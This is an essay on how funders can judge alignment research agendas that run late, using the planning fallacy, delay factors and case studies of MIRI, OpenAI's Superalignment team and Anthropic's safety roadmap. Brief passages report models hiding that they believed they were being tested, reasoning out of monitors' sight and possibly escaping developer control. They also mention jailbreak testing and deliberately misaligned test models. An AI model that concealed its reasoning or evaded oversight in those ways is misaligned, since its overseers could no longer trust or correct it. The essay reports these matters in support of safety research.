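# Judging alignment research agendas when work runs late and delivers less than promised

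## Why research plans run late, and why a deadline matters

AI alignment is research into making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a government-led grant fund, pays for work towards powerful systems that do this reliably, "without unintended or harmful behaviours". This is hard because engineers train a modern AI system on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so good behaviour in tests is only partial evidence of what the system will do elsewhere.

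A research agenda is a programme of work with an aim, a method and a stated or implied date. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK institute, launched the nonprofit Resolution with colleagues in 2026. Before anyone trains a "superintelligence", an AI far beyond human ability, Resolution aims to have principled reasons for confidence that it will be safe. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once and to automate as much of the research as possible. The founders give no delivery date, but they write that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and they discuss the difficulty of influencing the leading AI systems within two or three. Their implied deadline comes from when they expect the danger to arrive, not from a schedule of the work.

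The largest grants for alignment research agendas come from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is the biggest funder, and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. Resolution alone received $160 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which describes many of its numbers as best guesses, expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation this year and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. These totals cover more than alignment. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers and fund some outside ones. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project. Governments provide less money.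 The Alignment Project's first round awarded just over £27 million to more than 60 teams, and part of that came from companies and philanthropists.

### The planning fallacy

Nearly all of this money depends on plans written by people who hope to carry them out, and such plans tend to be too optimistic. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They singled out scientists and writers as "notoriously prone" to underestimate how long a project will take, even after long experience of missing their own schedules. Later authors widened the term, which now means the tendency to predict that one's own project will finish sooner, cost less and deliver more than similar projects did.

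Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the information that forecasters use. Someone who takes the inside view forecasts from the details of the plan: the steps, the people, the obstacles in sight. Someone who takes the outside view asks how similar projects turned out, and treats the new one as another member of that group, its reference class. (The 1977 text has "internal" and "external" approach; the current names came later.)

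The inside view goes wrong even when every detail in it is reasonable. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Any one of these conditions is unlikely to fail, but there are many of them. Suppose a research plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going to schedule. The chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one step slips, even though no single step is likely to.

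Adding a safety margin rarely corrects an underestimate, according to Kahneman and Tversky, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the first one. Neither penalties for underestimating nor awareness of the error reliably removes it. Buehler et al. (1994), who studied time estimates experimentally, describe the planning fallacy as holding pessimistic general theories while making optimistic judgments about specific cases. A researcher can sincerely believe that alignment projects run late and that their own will not, so a funder learns little by asking applicants whether they have allowed for delay.

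The best-known example is one of Kahneman's own projects, which he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In 1970s Israel, he was on a team preparing a high-school course and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

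Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average when asked how it compared. The members talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years. By then the Ministry of Education had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

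Fox had known the record of comparable teams all along, but until someone asked about it, his estimate was in the same range as everyone else's. The close match between the outside forecast and the outcome is weak evidence. Kahneman calls it "surely a fluke", and the record was one person's memory of a few teams. The story is useful because the gap was so large. The most cautious member of the team estimated two and a half years, while the fastest comparable team had needed seven.

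Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so an alignment forecast has no class of similar projects to draw on. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are close to unique in this way, and gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing overruns. Development costs in two different technologies may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which the two projects went over budget can be compared quite well, because an overrun depends on how realistic the planning was. Similarly, no record shows how long it takes to solve alignment, but there are records of how late research teams finished against their own target dates. Choosing the records still takes judgment, and an outside view based on a poor match can mislead.

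### Honest error and overstatement

The planners discussed so far have all been sincere. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) sort the causes of bad forecasts into honest mistakes, deliberate misstatement and bad luck. Luck should produce pleasant surprises about as often as unpleasant ones, though managers like to blame it. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) makes the same argument against blaming poor data, because errors caused by poor data would average out near zero and the actual forecast errors in transport projects do not.

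Deliberate misstatement arises from what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and wants something different. A funder who wants the best use of the money relies on an applicant who wants the grant and knows more about how hard the work is.

The Sydney Opera House's overrun shows both causes, politics and error. Its published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and it cost 102 million, nearly fifteen times as much. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that the state premier, Joe Cahill, publicised a low figure to win approval and rushed construction before an election, with orders to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The architect's son says that the real budget was eight times the published one. If so, politics accounts for a factor of eight and error for a little under two.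 The split is rough, because the son had reason to defend his father's reputation, but it shows how much of an apparent planning failure can come from deliberately publishing a low budget.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman argued for years over which cause matters more. Flyvbjerg (2021) reports in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that they eventually agreed both matter, and that the balance depends on the stakes and the pressure to win approval. Kahneman later wrote that errors in a first budget "are not always innocent".

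It is hard to say where alignment research falls on that scale. Applicants have a motive to oversell because the sums are now large and Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones. Some plainly resist it. Resolution's founders, for example, wrote in their launch post that all of their bets could fail and that they were not confident automation would work in time. There seems to be no good evidence that deliberate misstatement is common in the field, but a funder would be unwise to assume that it never happens.

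Honest error and deliberate overstatement need different remedies. Flyvbjerg expects honest planners to welcome the outside view, since they want to be accurate. But the curriculum team's members were honest and still ignored the record of similar projects when they heard it, so it seems safer for the funder to discount an applicant's forecast than to leave that to the applicant. A better forecasting method does little by itself against deliberate overstatement, because the applicant is not trying to be accurate. For these cases Flyvbjerg recommends independent review, a halt to projects with inflated claims, and consequences for people who repeatedly mislead. Milder equivalents for research grants would be a public record of what each team promised and payments that depend on results delivered by set dates.

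A funder can apply the outside view without knowing which cause applies, because this method relies on the results of past projects rather than the applicant's claims. But if applicants know that all funders divide promises by three, they can cancel the discount by tripling their promises, and an applicant who tells the truth looks worst. Flyvbjerg describes the same problem among cities competing for rail money, where a city loses out if it alone corrects its forecasts. Discounting therefore works properly only alongside some form of accountability.

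### When late means too late

Most research on overruns concerns projects that keep their value even when they finish late. The Sydney Opera House opened ten years late, and people still go to concerts there. With such projects, each month of delay usually loses about as much as the last. When the software for Germany's lorry toll failed, the government lost €156 million in revenue per month of delay, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, but it collected the tolls once the system worked.

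The curriculum team's textbook would presumably have been of some use in year two or three. By year eight, the people who had wanted it no longer did, so all the work was wasted.

Alignment research produces results for particular AI systems, which developers will build whether or not the research is ready. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI systems, will succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". An agenda's deadline is the date after which its result can no longer affect the systems it was meant for. Delay past that date destroys the result's value, whereas delaying a bridge mostly postpones its benefits.

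A method finished too late for one generation of models may still be useful for the next, as long as people can still apply it. They may not be able to if models from the earlier generation have already escaped their developers' control.

Another weakness of agendas like Resolution's is that a plan has no slack if its deadline is the date when the danger is expected to arrive. If researchers expect superintelligence in three years and plan three years of work, any overrun makes them late unless superintelligence also arrives later than expected.

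Some teams have begun to consider timing when they choose their research. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully explaining the mechanisms inside neural networks. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change was that AI systems were already misbehaving.

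Nobody knows when the deadline for alignment research will come, and people can move it, so a funder has to plan for a range of possible dates. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown to give alignment research time to keep up, with checks that rivals had slowed too, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Neither step by itself slowed AI development. Meanwhile, the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now expects powerful AI sooner than before.

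### Delay factor, payoff fraction and deadline

For example, a student might promise classmates revision notes on all twelve chapters of a textbook within two weeks, but take six weeks and cover four chapters.

The delay factor k is the actual duration divided by the promised one, which here is 6/2, or 3. The payoff fraction f is the share of the promised value that the work delivers, ignoring lateness. If all the chapters matter equally, f is 4/12, or 1/3. The deadline is the exam. If the exam is in week eight, the class gets a third of what it was promised, but if it is in week five, the class gets nothing, even though k and f are the same.

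Two changes make the example more like research. First, the teacher can call the exam without notice, so the class can only estimate the chance that it will not have happened by week six. Second, the student hands out each chapter as soon as it is done, finishing one every week and a half. If the exam then comes in week five, the class already has three chapters. Those chapters are partial results, which are outputs that are useful even if the rest never comes.

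f is harder to estimate for research than for revision notes. A safety argument with nine of its ten steps in place may be worth nine-tenths of the whole, or almost nothing if the other steps depend on the missing one. It is also easy to count the same loss twice, for example by setting f to zero because nobody used the curriculum team's book, and then discounting again for lateness. The team took eight years instead of two, so k was about 4, but it finished the book, so f may have been close to 1. The book's value fell to zero because it missed the deadline.

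A funder starts by writing down what the researchers promised and by when, in terms an outsider could later check. The funder then uses records of comparable projects to estimate a range for k, which AI assistance may or may not narrow, and uses what those projects delivered to estimate a range for f. The discounted payoff is then multiplied by the chance that the work will be finished early enough before the deadline to be used. The funder compares agendas only after these steps, because the agenda that promises the most may also lose the most from delay. Finally, the funder decides how to pay. Paying in stages lets the funder see that an agenda is slipping while some of the money can still be moved elsewhere.

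## What alignment agendas promised and what arrived

A funder can tell how late an agenda is only by comparing it with a written promise. Alignment researchers rarely write their promises in a form that outsiders could check, so the funder usually has to rewrite the agenda as a short list of claims, each with a deliverable, a date, the authors' stated confidence and a test of success.

### Writing an agenda as claims

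Anthropic already publishes some of its safety plans in nearly this form. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, and its *Previous goals* (2026) lists those it has completed, changed or retired. One goal from February 2026 concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI system past its safeguards. The deliverable was an in-house method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which rewards people for finding them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and the company had "moderate confidence". The test was a report comparing the in-house findings with the outsiders'.

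Most agendas need more interpretation, starting with the dates. To compute the delay factor k, a funder needs both the start date and the due date, and a vague date can change the result substantially. Suppose a team says at the end of April 2025 that it will finish "by 2027", and finishes at the end of 2028, after 44 months. If the team meant the start of 2027, it had planned for 20 months, and k is 2.2. If it meant the end of 2027, it had planned for 32 months, and k is 1.4. It is easier and less awkward for a funder to settle the exact date before making the grant.

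Research agendas should state their confidence in each goal as a number, because words like "moderate" or "optimistic" fit any outcome and can't be scored. A single forecast doesn't reveal much, since claims made with 70% confidence should fail three times in ten. But if a team gives 70% to each of ten goals and meets four, it was probably overconfident, and the funder can adjust for that when judging its next plan.

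The test works best if someone other than the authors can apply it. Many promises depend on staff, computing power or other resources that other people must supply, and the funder should list these as separate claims. Otherwise it is hard to tell later whether the work fell short because the research was harder than expected or because the resources never came. When the authors revise a claim, the funder should keep the old version and add the new one beneath it, so that a team can't hide a delay by changing the date.

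### MIRI's 2017 research directions

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley and one of the oldest organisations in alignment research, started a set of new research directions and kept most of the work private. Engineers build today's AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little to reduce its errors, and the finished network is very hard to understand. MIRI wanted other foundations for AI that would make a system's thinking transparent and the system possible to align.

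In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on these directions but was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later MIRI (2020) published a statement by its executive director, Nate Soares, that the project had "largely failed". Soares meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame their own execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory.

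They lost hope partly because, as Soares wrote, they were "moving too slowly" given how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Soares argued that the field works under a deadline, so a team that is too slow does better to give up and try something with a real chance of arriving in time.

That argument compares how long the research would take with how long remains, but the 2020 update gives neither figure. It also gives no date by which MIRI had expected a result, so there is no promised duration to divide by and k is undefined for this agenda. The payoff fraction f is just as hard to estimate, because there is no list of promised results to count against and outsiders could not see most of the work.

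The missing dates also make it impossible to say whether "steady progress" was wrong. Suppose the project needed thirty years and MIRI completed a tenth of it in the first three. Its progress would have been steady, but if AGI was fifteen years away, stopping would still have been right. Donors who read the 2019 report could not tell whether the project was in this position or nearly finished.

MIRI forecast its spending much more precisely. It projected a 2020 budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million, with a best guess of $6.8 million, and later expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, about 9% above the best guess. MIRI explained that the difference came largely from relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. Even a rough forecast like this for the research, such as a 50% chance of one working example by the end of 2019, would have given donors something to check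 a year before the project's leaders lost hope.

The cost of the failed directions is unclear. By the time of the update, donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The 2017 directions were MIRI's largest focus, but it ran many other programmes and did not break down the spending. Half of one year's budget would be about $3.7 million, and the work ran for about three years.

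Some of those other programmes produced public results in 2020, including Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents. A donor who had backed MIRI as a whole could fairly count these results, but a donor assessing the 2017 directions should leave them out, because any agenda can look productive if it is credited with results from other programmes.

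MIRI abandoned its 2017 research directions, so the time it spent on them is only a lower bound on the time needed. The abandonment was not quite complete, because some staff kept trying to rescue the work after MIRI's leaders had moved on. MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure itself, and it postponed its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

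OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) made a far more specific promise, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It announced a new team for this, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team would first build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it with vast amounts of computing power to work on aligning superintelligence.

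Leike divided the four years into stages in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The interview and the announcement give a funder enough information to write the agenda down as claims.

| Claim | Date | Stated confidence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team knows which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher | July 2025 | None | The team would trust a system that it had aligned with them |
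| The automated alignment researcher is mostly finished | July 2026 | Conditional on AI being capable enough | None |
| The core technical challenges are solved | July 2027 | "Optimistic", but "not guaranteed" | Evidence convinces the machine learning and safety community |
| The effort receives 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Over four years | A commitment | None |

This was a good set of claims for its time. The test for the main claim, given in a footnote, is demanding and leaves the verdict to people outside the company, though OpenAI did not specify how many of them must be convinced. OpenAI also gave no probability of success. The closest substitute is a second-hand report from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and told listeners that Leike thought the team had "a real shot".

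Leike chose four years because he wanted a very ambitious goal that still felt achievable, and a result that people could use even if AI progressed very fast. So the date came partly from the expected deadline, as it did for Resolution. Leike also told AXRP that the project might take longer if AI was not yet capable enough to automate the research, "but for the best reasons". That condition is sensible because slow AI progress would probably push back the deadline too. If the project then finished two years late, a funder would compute a k of 1.5, even though the work might have lost none of its value.

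None of this came into play, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The team had existed for about ten and a half months, or 22% of its planned four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. In December 2023 the team had published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

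Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, but Leike complained publicly of "struggling for compute" when he left.

It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short of its pledge. One source said that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first with most of it in the last year. At 5% a year, the team should have received a little over 4% by the time OpenAI dissolved it. If most of the compute was due in the final year, OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing by then without breaking its word. The sources' account of "nothing close to 20%" rules out 20% a year but is compatible with the other two schedules. OpenAI had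 also pledged the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many of its teams to contribute, so it could argue that their work counted too. A one-line schedule in the original announcement would have removed most of this doubt.

The Superalignment record gives a funder very little evidence about how long alignment research takes, because the team lost its compute and its leaders and was then disbanded before the research had time to run late. It is better evidence about what can happen to research inside a company with other priorities. Kahn's sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence to argue for the team's compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five sources said access to compute got worse after that. Another said the team had trouble getting compute from the start,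 which would mean the pledge was weak even while Sutskever was there to defend it.

The four-year aim expires in July 2027, seven months from now, so it has no delay factor yet. Both of Leike's intermediate dates fell after the team had ended. When it ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that Kahn summarises as more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. OpenAI has since met a separate goal on time, an automated research intern, but that is far short of a solution to superintelligence alignment. The research community does not seem close to convinced that the problem is solved. Donors are still paying Resolution to look for a solution, which suggests that none exists yet. It would be very surprising if anyone passed OpenAI's test by July.

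### Interpretability and the changed goal

Interpretability has had more than one goal, and they are easy to confuse. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI".

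If both phrases describe roughly the same achievement, then Amodei already expected his company's goal to run late when he announced it. The goal was 1.7 to 2.7 years away, depending on which end of 2027 he meant, while the bet was on five to ten years. Dividing the bet by the goal gives an implied k of about 2 to 6. That is probably too harsh, since an MRI for very advanced AI may be much harder to achieve than detecting most problems in present models. But it shows why a funder should ask for a forecast as well as a goal. Leaders often set goals to motivate people, and it isn't dishonest to set one they think will probably slip.

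The 2027 goal also needs a test, because "reliably", "most" and "problems" could each mean several things. Amodei's essay suggests one. Anthropic had recently asked one group to plant an alignment problem in a model and several other groups to find it. More than one group succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A funder could restate the goal as a prediction that, by December 31, 2027, auditors using interpretability tools will find at least 80% of the problems that an outside group has planted in twenty models. The figures are arbitrary, and planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, but everyone could check the prediction at the end of 2027.

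Anthropic has made progress towards this goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. One AI model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the method did better than agents without it. But Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so the goal remains unmet, with at most about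 a year left.

Many interpretability researchers were working towards a full account of the mechanisms inside a neural network. Two leading teams have now moved away from that goal, starting with Google DeepMind's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team explained that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and now picked problems that bear directly on making AGI go well.

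The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to split a model's internal activity into separate, readable concepts. They measured success mainly by how accurately they could rebuild the original activity from these concepts. That score improved, but they did not know what score would be good enough or what a better one would let them do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little from the first half of 2024, when he was leading the work.

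The team learned more once it tried sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false, but the technique was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Even an objective metric can fail to measure progress towards the deliverable, and the team had spent months improving one without finding out whether the project was on schedule.

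This month, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it has turned towards nearer-term safety work. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. The team is moving from pursuing full understanding, which had no public date, to monitoring models for hidden misbehaviour. If anything, this brings the team closer to Amodei's 2027 goal.

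A funder has to record such a change differently from a delay. Suppose a team promises a complete map of a network in three years. If the map arrives after five years, k is 5/3, or about 1.7. If the team abandons the map after three years, k is undefined. If it delivers a good lie detector six months after that, the funder should mark the map as undelivered and enter the lie detector as a new claim with its own starting date. Recording a k of 3.5/3, or about 1.2, would be wrong because the map never arrived.

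A change of goal can be a good decision and still count as a failed forecast. Google DeepMind says it changed goals partly because progress in ambitious interpretability, both its own and other people's, had been disappointing. It also saw better opportunities, because newer models behave in safety-relevant ways that nobody could have studied a few years earlier. A funder can approve of the change and still consider the missed goal when judging the next ambitious proposal.

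Changing the goal also leaves open whether the old one was achievable. Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view as that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", though the Google DeepMind post allows that it might work with more time and investment. Cammarata is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design of one well-studied image model raise the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to at least 99%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and interpretable neurons are still some way from a complete account of a large language model. But if he is right, the two teams may have stepped back from a goal that was closer than it looked. Whether interpretability deserves more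 money is a separate question from how its past promises turned out.

Changing goals frequently carries a risk. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic complained that whole areas of AI safety no longer even try to solve misalignment, and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that these can substantially reduce the risk from misalignment. They may be right about where progress comes from, but the critic's worry still matters for scoring, because researchers who keep moving to goals they can meet will have an excellent record of finishing on time whether or not they ever solve the original problem.

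### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Only Anthropic's roadmap contains enough dates to compute delay factors, and most of it is not about alignment. Anthropic (2026) sorts its goals into security (preventing theft or sabotage of its models), safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment (ensuring the models do not cause harm of their own accord) and policy. By these definitions, the archive contains one alignment goal.

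The jailbreak goal belongs under safeguards because it concerns people misusing a model. Anthropic set it on February 19, 2026 and completed it on October 6, taking 229 of the 316 days it had allowed, so k is 0.72. The company compared its automated system with the bug bounty on eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

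This is a strong result, but the published comparison covers only biological weapons, while the original goal also covered chemical ones. Anthropic also designed the test, ran it and judged the outcome itself.

Another safeguards goal was a report on how long the company should keep customers' data, which matters because deleted records cannot reveal misuse. Anthropic allowed 41 days and took 38, so k is 0.93. The headline version of the goal spoke of setting new roadmap goals based on the report. The detailed version also let the company announce that it would not set any, and that is what it did in May. It met its promise as written and on time, though a reader of the headline would have expected more. (It did start a large project on data retention, without putting a date for it on the roadmap.)

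On security, Anthropic promised in February to choose and begin one to three "moonshot" projects by April 1. It chose two and recorded this on April 2, so k was about 1. One was a prototype for proving that an output came from a particular AI model and not from one an attacker had altered. The company set a deadline of September 30 and reported success, but it also replaced the name "provable inference" with the broader "inference verification". The new name would give a funder who had required a strict proof reason to ask whether the prototype provides one.

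The other project began with an inventory of what Anthropic would need to run its most important work under extreme security, with first estimates of cost and time. On April 2 the company promised this by May 15, 43 days later. On May 5 it moved the date to September 30 so that staff could work on another security goal, which it thought would do more for safety. It finished on the new date, 181 days after the promise, so k is 4.2. It had also built prototype environments, but it had done little on the physical security controls in the plan.

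The same project was exactly on time when measured against its revised date. Anyone who saw only the latest roadmap would record a k of 1 for work that took more than four times as long as first estimated. But Anthropic keeps a dated log of every change and the reason for it, even the correction of a mistyped deadline.

An outside view should include delays that the company chose, because teams with several projects often change their priorities, and leaving those delays out would make future projects look faster than they are. The reason for the delay also makes no difference to someone who needed the inventory by May. Counting it might still seem unfair, since the company's estimate of the work may have been quite accurate, and the people it moved may have done more good elsewhere. The case for leaving out such delays is better when a grant pays for dedicated staff whom nobody can reassign.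 OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such protection, and its compute went elsewhere too.

The policy goal was a set of proposals for governments, due on July 1. Anthropic recorded it as complete on July 8, after 139 days instead of the planned 132, so k, the ratio of actual to planned time, is at most 1.05.

The remaining goal, on alignment, was "Upholding Claude's Constitution". Anthropic has published this constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its AI model Claude to have. The company promised to keep the public version current, check samples of its training data against it, assess each major new model's behaviour with tools including interpretability, and test its own safety arguments thoroughly. The goal was due on October 1, and Anthropic retired it on October 19.

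Anthropic said it had delivered parts of this. Its public constitution was up to date, and all the recent reports accompanying its models included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Anthropic had been only moderately confident about the interpretability work, which it delivered, but highly confident about the rest of the assessments, which seem to include the testing that fell short.

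The company ran the check on training data for a while, then stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The reviews may already have been good enough. But the check may also have been too weak to find subtle conflicts with the constitution, since the company designed it to look for glaring ones that Claude itself could detect. Planting known problems in the data and counting how many the check caught would help to tell these explanations apart.

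Anthropic also reworded the goal in July. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes, and now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, but it also extends the deadline if deployment comes after the internal change.

The retired goal has no delay factor because Anthropic stopped pursuing it in that form before finishing every part. The company is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, and for now it promises only to keep the public constitution current. The roadmap's goals for security, safeguards, policy and the monitoring of internal AI development have target dates between December 2026 and July 2027, but outsiders can no longer check the part of the plan closest to alignment research against a date. This gap comes at a bad time because Anthropic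 thinks it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### The promises side by side

The four records yield six delay factors, with a median of about 1.0 and a mean of about 1.5. Without the security inventory project, the mean would be 0.94. These factors don't show that alignment research usually runs on time, because none of them comes from alignment research. All six come from one company in one year, for tasks it expected to take between six weeks and ten and a half months. The longer and more ambitious alignment goals either had no target date, have a target date that is still in the future, or ended before anyone finished them.

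The sample is also self-reported and selected. Anthropic chose which goals to make public and judged its own success on every goal in its archive. A company that expects outsiders to check its list has some reason to pick goals it can meet. MIRI and Google DeepMind published their disappointments voluntarily. A commenter thanking Nanda for *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that "Most people pivot quietly," and teams that publish their disappointments may differ from those that don't.

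| Promise | Kind of work | Date or time allowed | Outcome by December 2026 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: new foundations for AI that people can align | Alignment | No date in the 2020 update | Leaders gave it up as their main work after about three years | None |
| OpenAI: solve the core challenges of superintelligence alignment | Alignment | July 2027 | Team dissolved after ten and a half months; unsolved | None yet |
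| OpenAI: 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | Resources for alignment | Four years, no schedule | Team never got close to 20%, according to Kahn's sources | None |
| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most model problems | Alignment | 2027 | Useful tools, not yet reliable enough | None yet |
| Google DeepMind: reverse-engineer neural networks completely | Alignment | No public date | Goal changed in 2025 | None |
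| Anthropic's interpretability team: understand neural networks fully | Alignment | No public date | Priorities changed, as Lindsey reports | None |
| Anthropic: uphold Claude's constitution | Alignment | 224 days | Retired after 242 days, partly unmet | None |
| Anthropic: automated search for jailbreaks | Safeguards | 316 days | Completed in 229 days | 0.72 |
| Anthropic: report on data retention | Safeguards | 41 days | Completed in 38 days | 0.93 |
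| Anthropic: choose and begin security projects | Security | 41 days | Completed within 42 days | About 1.0 |
| Anthropic: prototype for verifying model outputs | Security | 181 days | Completed in 181 days | 1.0 |
| Anthropic: inventory for extreme security | Security | 43 days | Completed in 181 days, after a change of priorities | 4.2 |
| Anthropic: proposals for policymakers | Policy | 132 days | Completed within 139 days | At most 1.05 |

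## Choosing a delay factor from finished and abandoned projects

None of the six delay factors in Anthropic's record comes from alignment research, so a funder has to borrow figures from other fields. The usual method is reference class forecasting, a procedure for taking the outside view. The funder chooses a class of similar past projects, divides each project's actual time by its promised time, and sorts the ratios to see how widely they vary. The funder then decides where in that range the new project probably belongs, and changes that placement only if there is evidence for it.

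Suppose a team promises a new auditing tool in three years, and seven comparable projects took 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 times as long as promised. The median is 1.7, which puts the tool about five years away. Two of the seven took at least 2.5 times as long, so the funder should also be ready to wait seven and a half years or more.

It helps to choose the delay factor before looking at the team's date, because people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced estate agents visited a house and valued it. Each agent had a booklet about the house, and the booklets differed only in the asking price, which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 11%. The agents' valuations rose and fell with the asking price, though the agents insisted that it had made no difference.

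### How late projects run

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of their honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, 1.6 times as long. The students also predicted when they would finish if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". These worst-case estimates averaged 48.6 days, about a week less than the actual average, and 19 of the 37 students took longer than their own estimate. A funder who asks a team for its worst case may therefore get something close to the median completion time.

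Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so it makes sense to multiply a team's forecast by k instead of ignoring it. Many students finished within five or ten days of their best guess and some finished far later, but almost nobody finished much earlier.

Everyday jobs ran late too. In a second study, students expected to finish academic work such as essays in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They expected to finish other jobs, such as fixing a bicycle, in 5.0 days and took 9.2, so k was about 1.8 for both. The students were 74% sure of finishing the academic work on time, but did so only 37% of the time. *Backward planning* reports that later researchers found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work tasks.

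Buehler and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished were about as optimistic as those who did not. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that could happen. This group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. The remedy made them as likely to guess too late as too early, but their typical error was 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 days for students who had received no help.

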